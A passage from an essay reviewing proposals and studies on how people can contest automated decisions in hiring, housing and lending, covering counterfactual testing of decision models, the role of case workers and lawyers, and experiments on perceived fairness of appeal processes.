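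Stewart's version is the most detailed. A refused applicant would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system and could submit up to 50 altered applications. Each would return a score, a margin of uncertainty and a ranking, but nothing about the model's workings. The operator would have to use the version that made the original decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant. Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

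- the change turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse;
- it moves the applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves the ranking by more than 5 points when the applicant is close to the threshold;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Replacing her name with "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58, and replacing older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69. The employer would then have to justify these differences.

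The three results are not equally good evidence. A name has nothing to do with engineering, so an effect of 0.16 is suspicious even though changing the name would not have got her the job. The newer technologies are different skills, which an employer may legitimately want. Changing the graduation year while leaving 25 years of experience on the CV describes an applicant who could hardly exist, so the model's score may mean little. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should make no difference, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

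Huang and Grote point out that testing for discrimination by changing one characteristic at a time can miss some cases. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were either white or a man, but accept her if she were both. With six characteristics that each have two values, there are 63 combinations of changes to test, more than Stewart's limit allows. Raising the limit would make it easier for people to reconstruct the model or extract private information from it.

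An operator could also make the test copy behave better than the live system, as carmakers have done to cheat in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. The proposal is untested, and its estimated cost, a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system, is based on comparisons with credit disputes and data requests.

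### Help from people who know the system

An applicant who is allowed 50 queries still has to think of the right ones. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to the tests. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker, who would know what to ask.

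*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what such helpers do. It draws on interviews with applicants, helpers and officials near Chennai in India and in the Boston area. The Indian applicants, members of the Indigenous Irula community, were seeking free title deeds to land, which they needed before they could build houses. The American applicants were trying to get or keep subsidised housing. People made these decisions without algorithms, so the findings apply to automated systems only by analogy.

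Explanations were necessary but not enough. One applicant near Boston successfully appealed the housing authority's refusal to give her priority status, guided by a case manager who understood the refusal. The applicant later said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." A clearer letter would not have removed her reluctance to appeal, which came from not wanting to make trouble as an immigrant. She said she would not appeal again.

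Lawyers also knew which facts counted. One said that tenants facing the loss of their housing often just apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would instead explain that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that a doctor will review the medication, which gives the authority a reason to expect a change. Karusala and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations come with a list of common defences. The tenant in the rent case could learn from such a list that back pay doesn't count as usual income.

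In India, officials sometimes claimed that they had never received an application. Workers from a local charity told families to keep copies, and at each follow-up meeting they asked the official to sign and date the copy. This gave the applicant a paper receipt that the office could not alter, which did what Zhao wants from a second record without cryptography. When officials still didn't respond, the charity used freedom of information requests, and its lawyer could threaten to go to court. In one case, officials repeatedly denied widows' benefits to a group of women because their missing husbands had no death certificates. The women staged a sit-in, and the officials then granted the benefits immediately.

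One American lawyer preparing a case against landlords' tenant-screening software investigated it partly by testing which applications it accepted. This resembles the testing that Stewart proposes, but a lawyer carried it out, and housing charities helped find people the software had rejected.

The study probably overstates how much helpers matter. Karusala and colleagues reached many of the applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so they probably met fewer people who won alone or gave up early. They also did not compare success rates with and without help. Still, the interviews show obstacles that would not appear in a decision record, such as a ten-day deadline to answer a letter sent to a homeless shelter.

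In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would need to contest a decision by a system that detects illegal holiday lets. The participants wanted help from others in making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. Many operators could easily meet the last request by adding a name and a contact to the record. Karusala and colleagues cite research by Lyons and co-authors in which people preferred a human to an algorithm as the reviewer of a disputed decision, because a human offered more chance of dialogue and influence.

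### Perceived fairness

Neither people's preferences nor experiments on whether a process seems fair show which process corrects more mistakes. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants descriptions of a fictional loan process, varying whether it included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Some participants read about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a home.

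The researchers measured two kinds of perceived fairness separately. Explanations improved informational fairness, which concerns what the bank tells applicants. A right to contest the decision improved procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reaches it. Both kinds were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes affected either kind, though an effect remains possible.

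In the more detailed results, participants could still give low ratings to their chance of being heard and influencing the outcome, even when they had a right to contest the decision. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. An earlier experiment by Vaccaro and co-authors, which the researchers cite, found that none of the appeal designs it tested made decisions seem fairer.

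None of the 267 participants had a real refusal to overturn. An operator could make its process seem fairer by adding an appeal that never changes a decision, and a process that people dislike could still correct most errors. To find out what helps people win, researchers would have to randomly assign people with real refusals to different kinds of help, such as a specific explanation, the data on file or a case worker, and count how many decisions the operator reversed.
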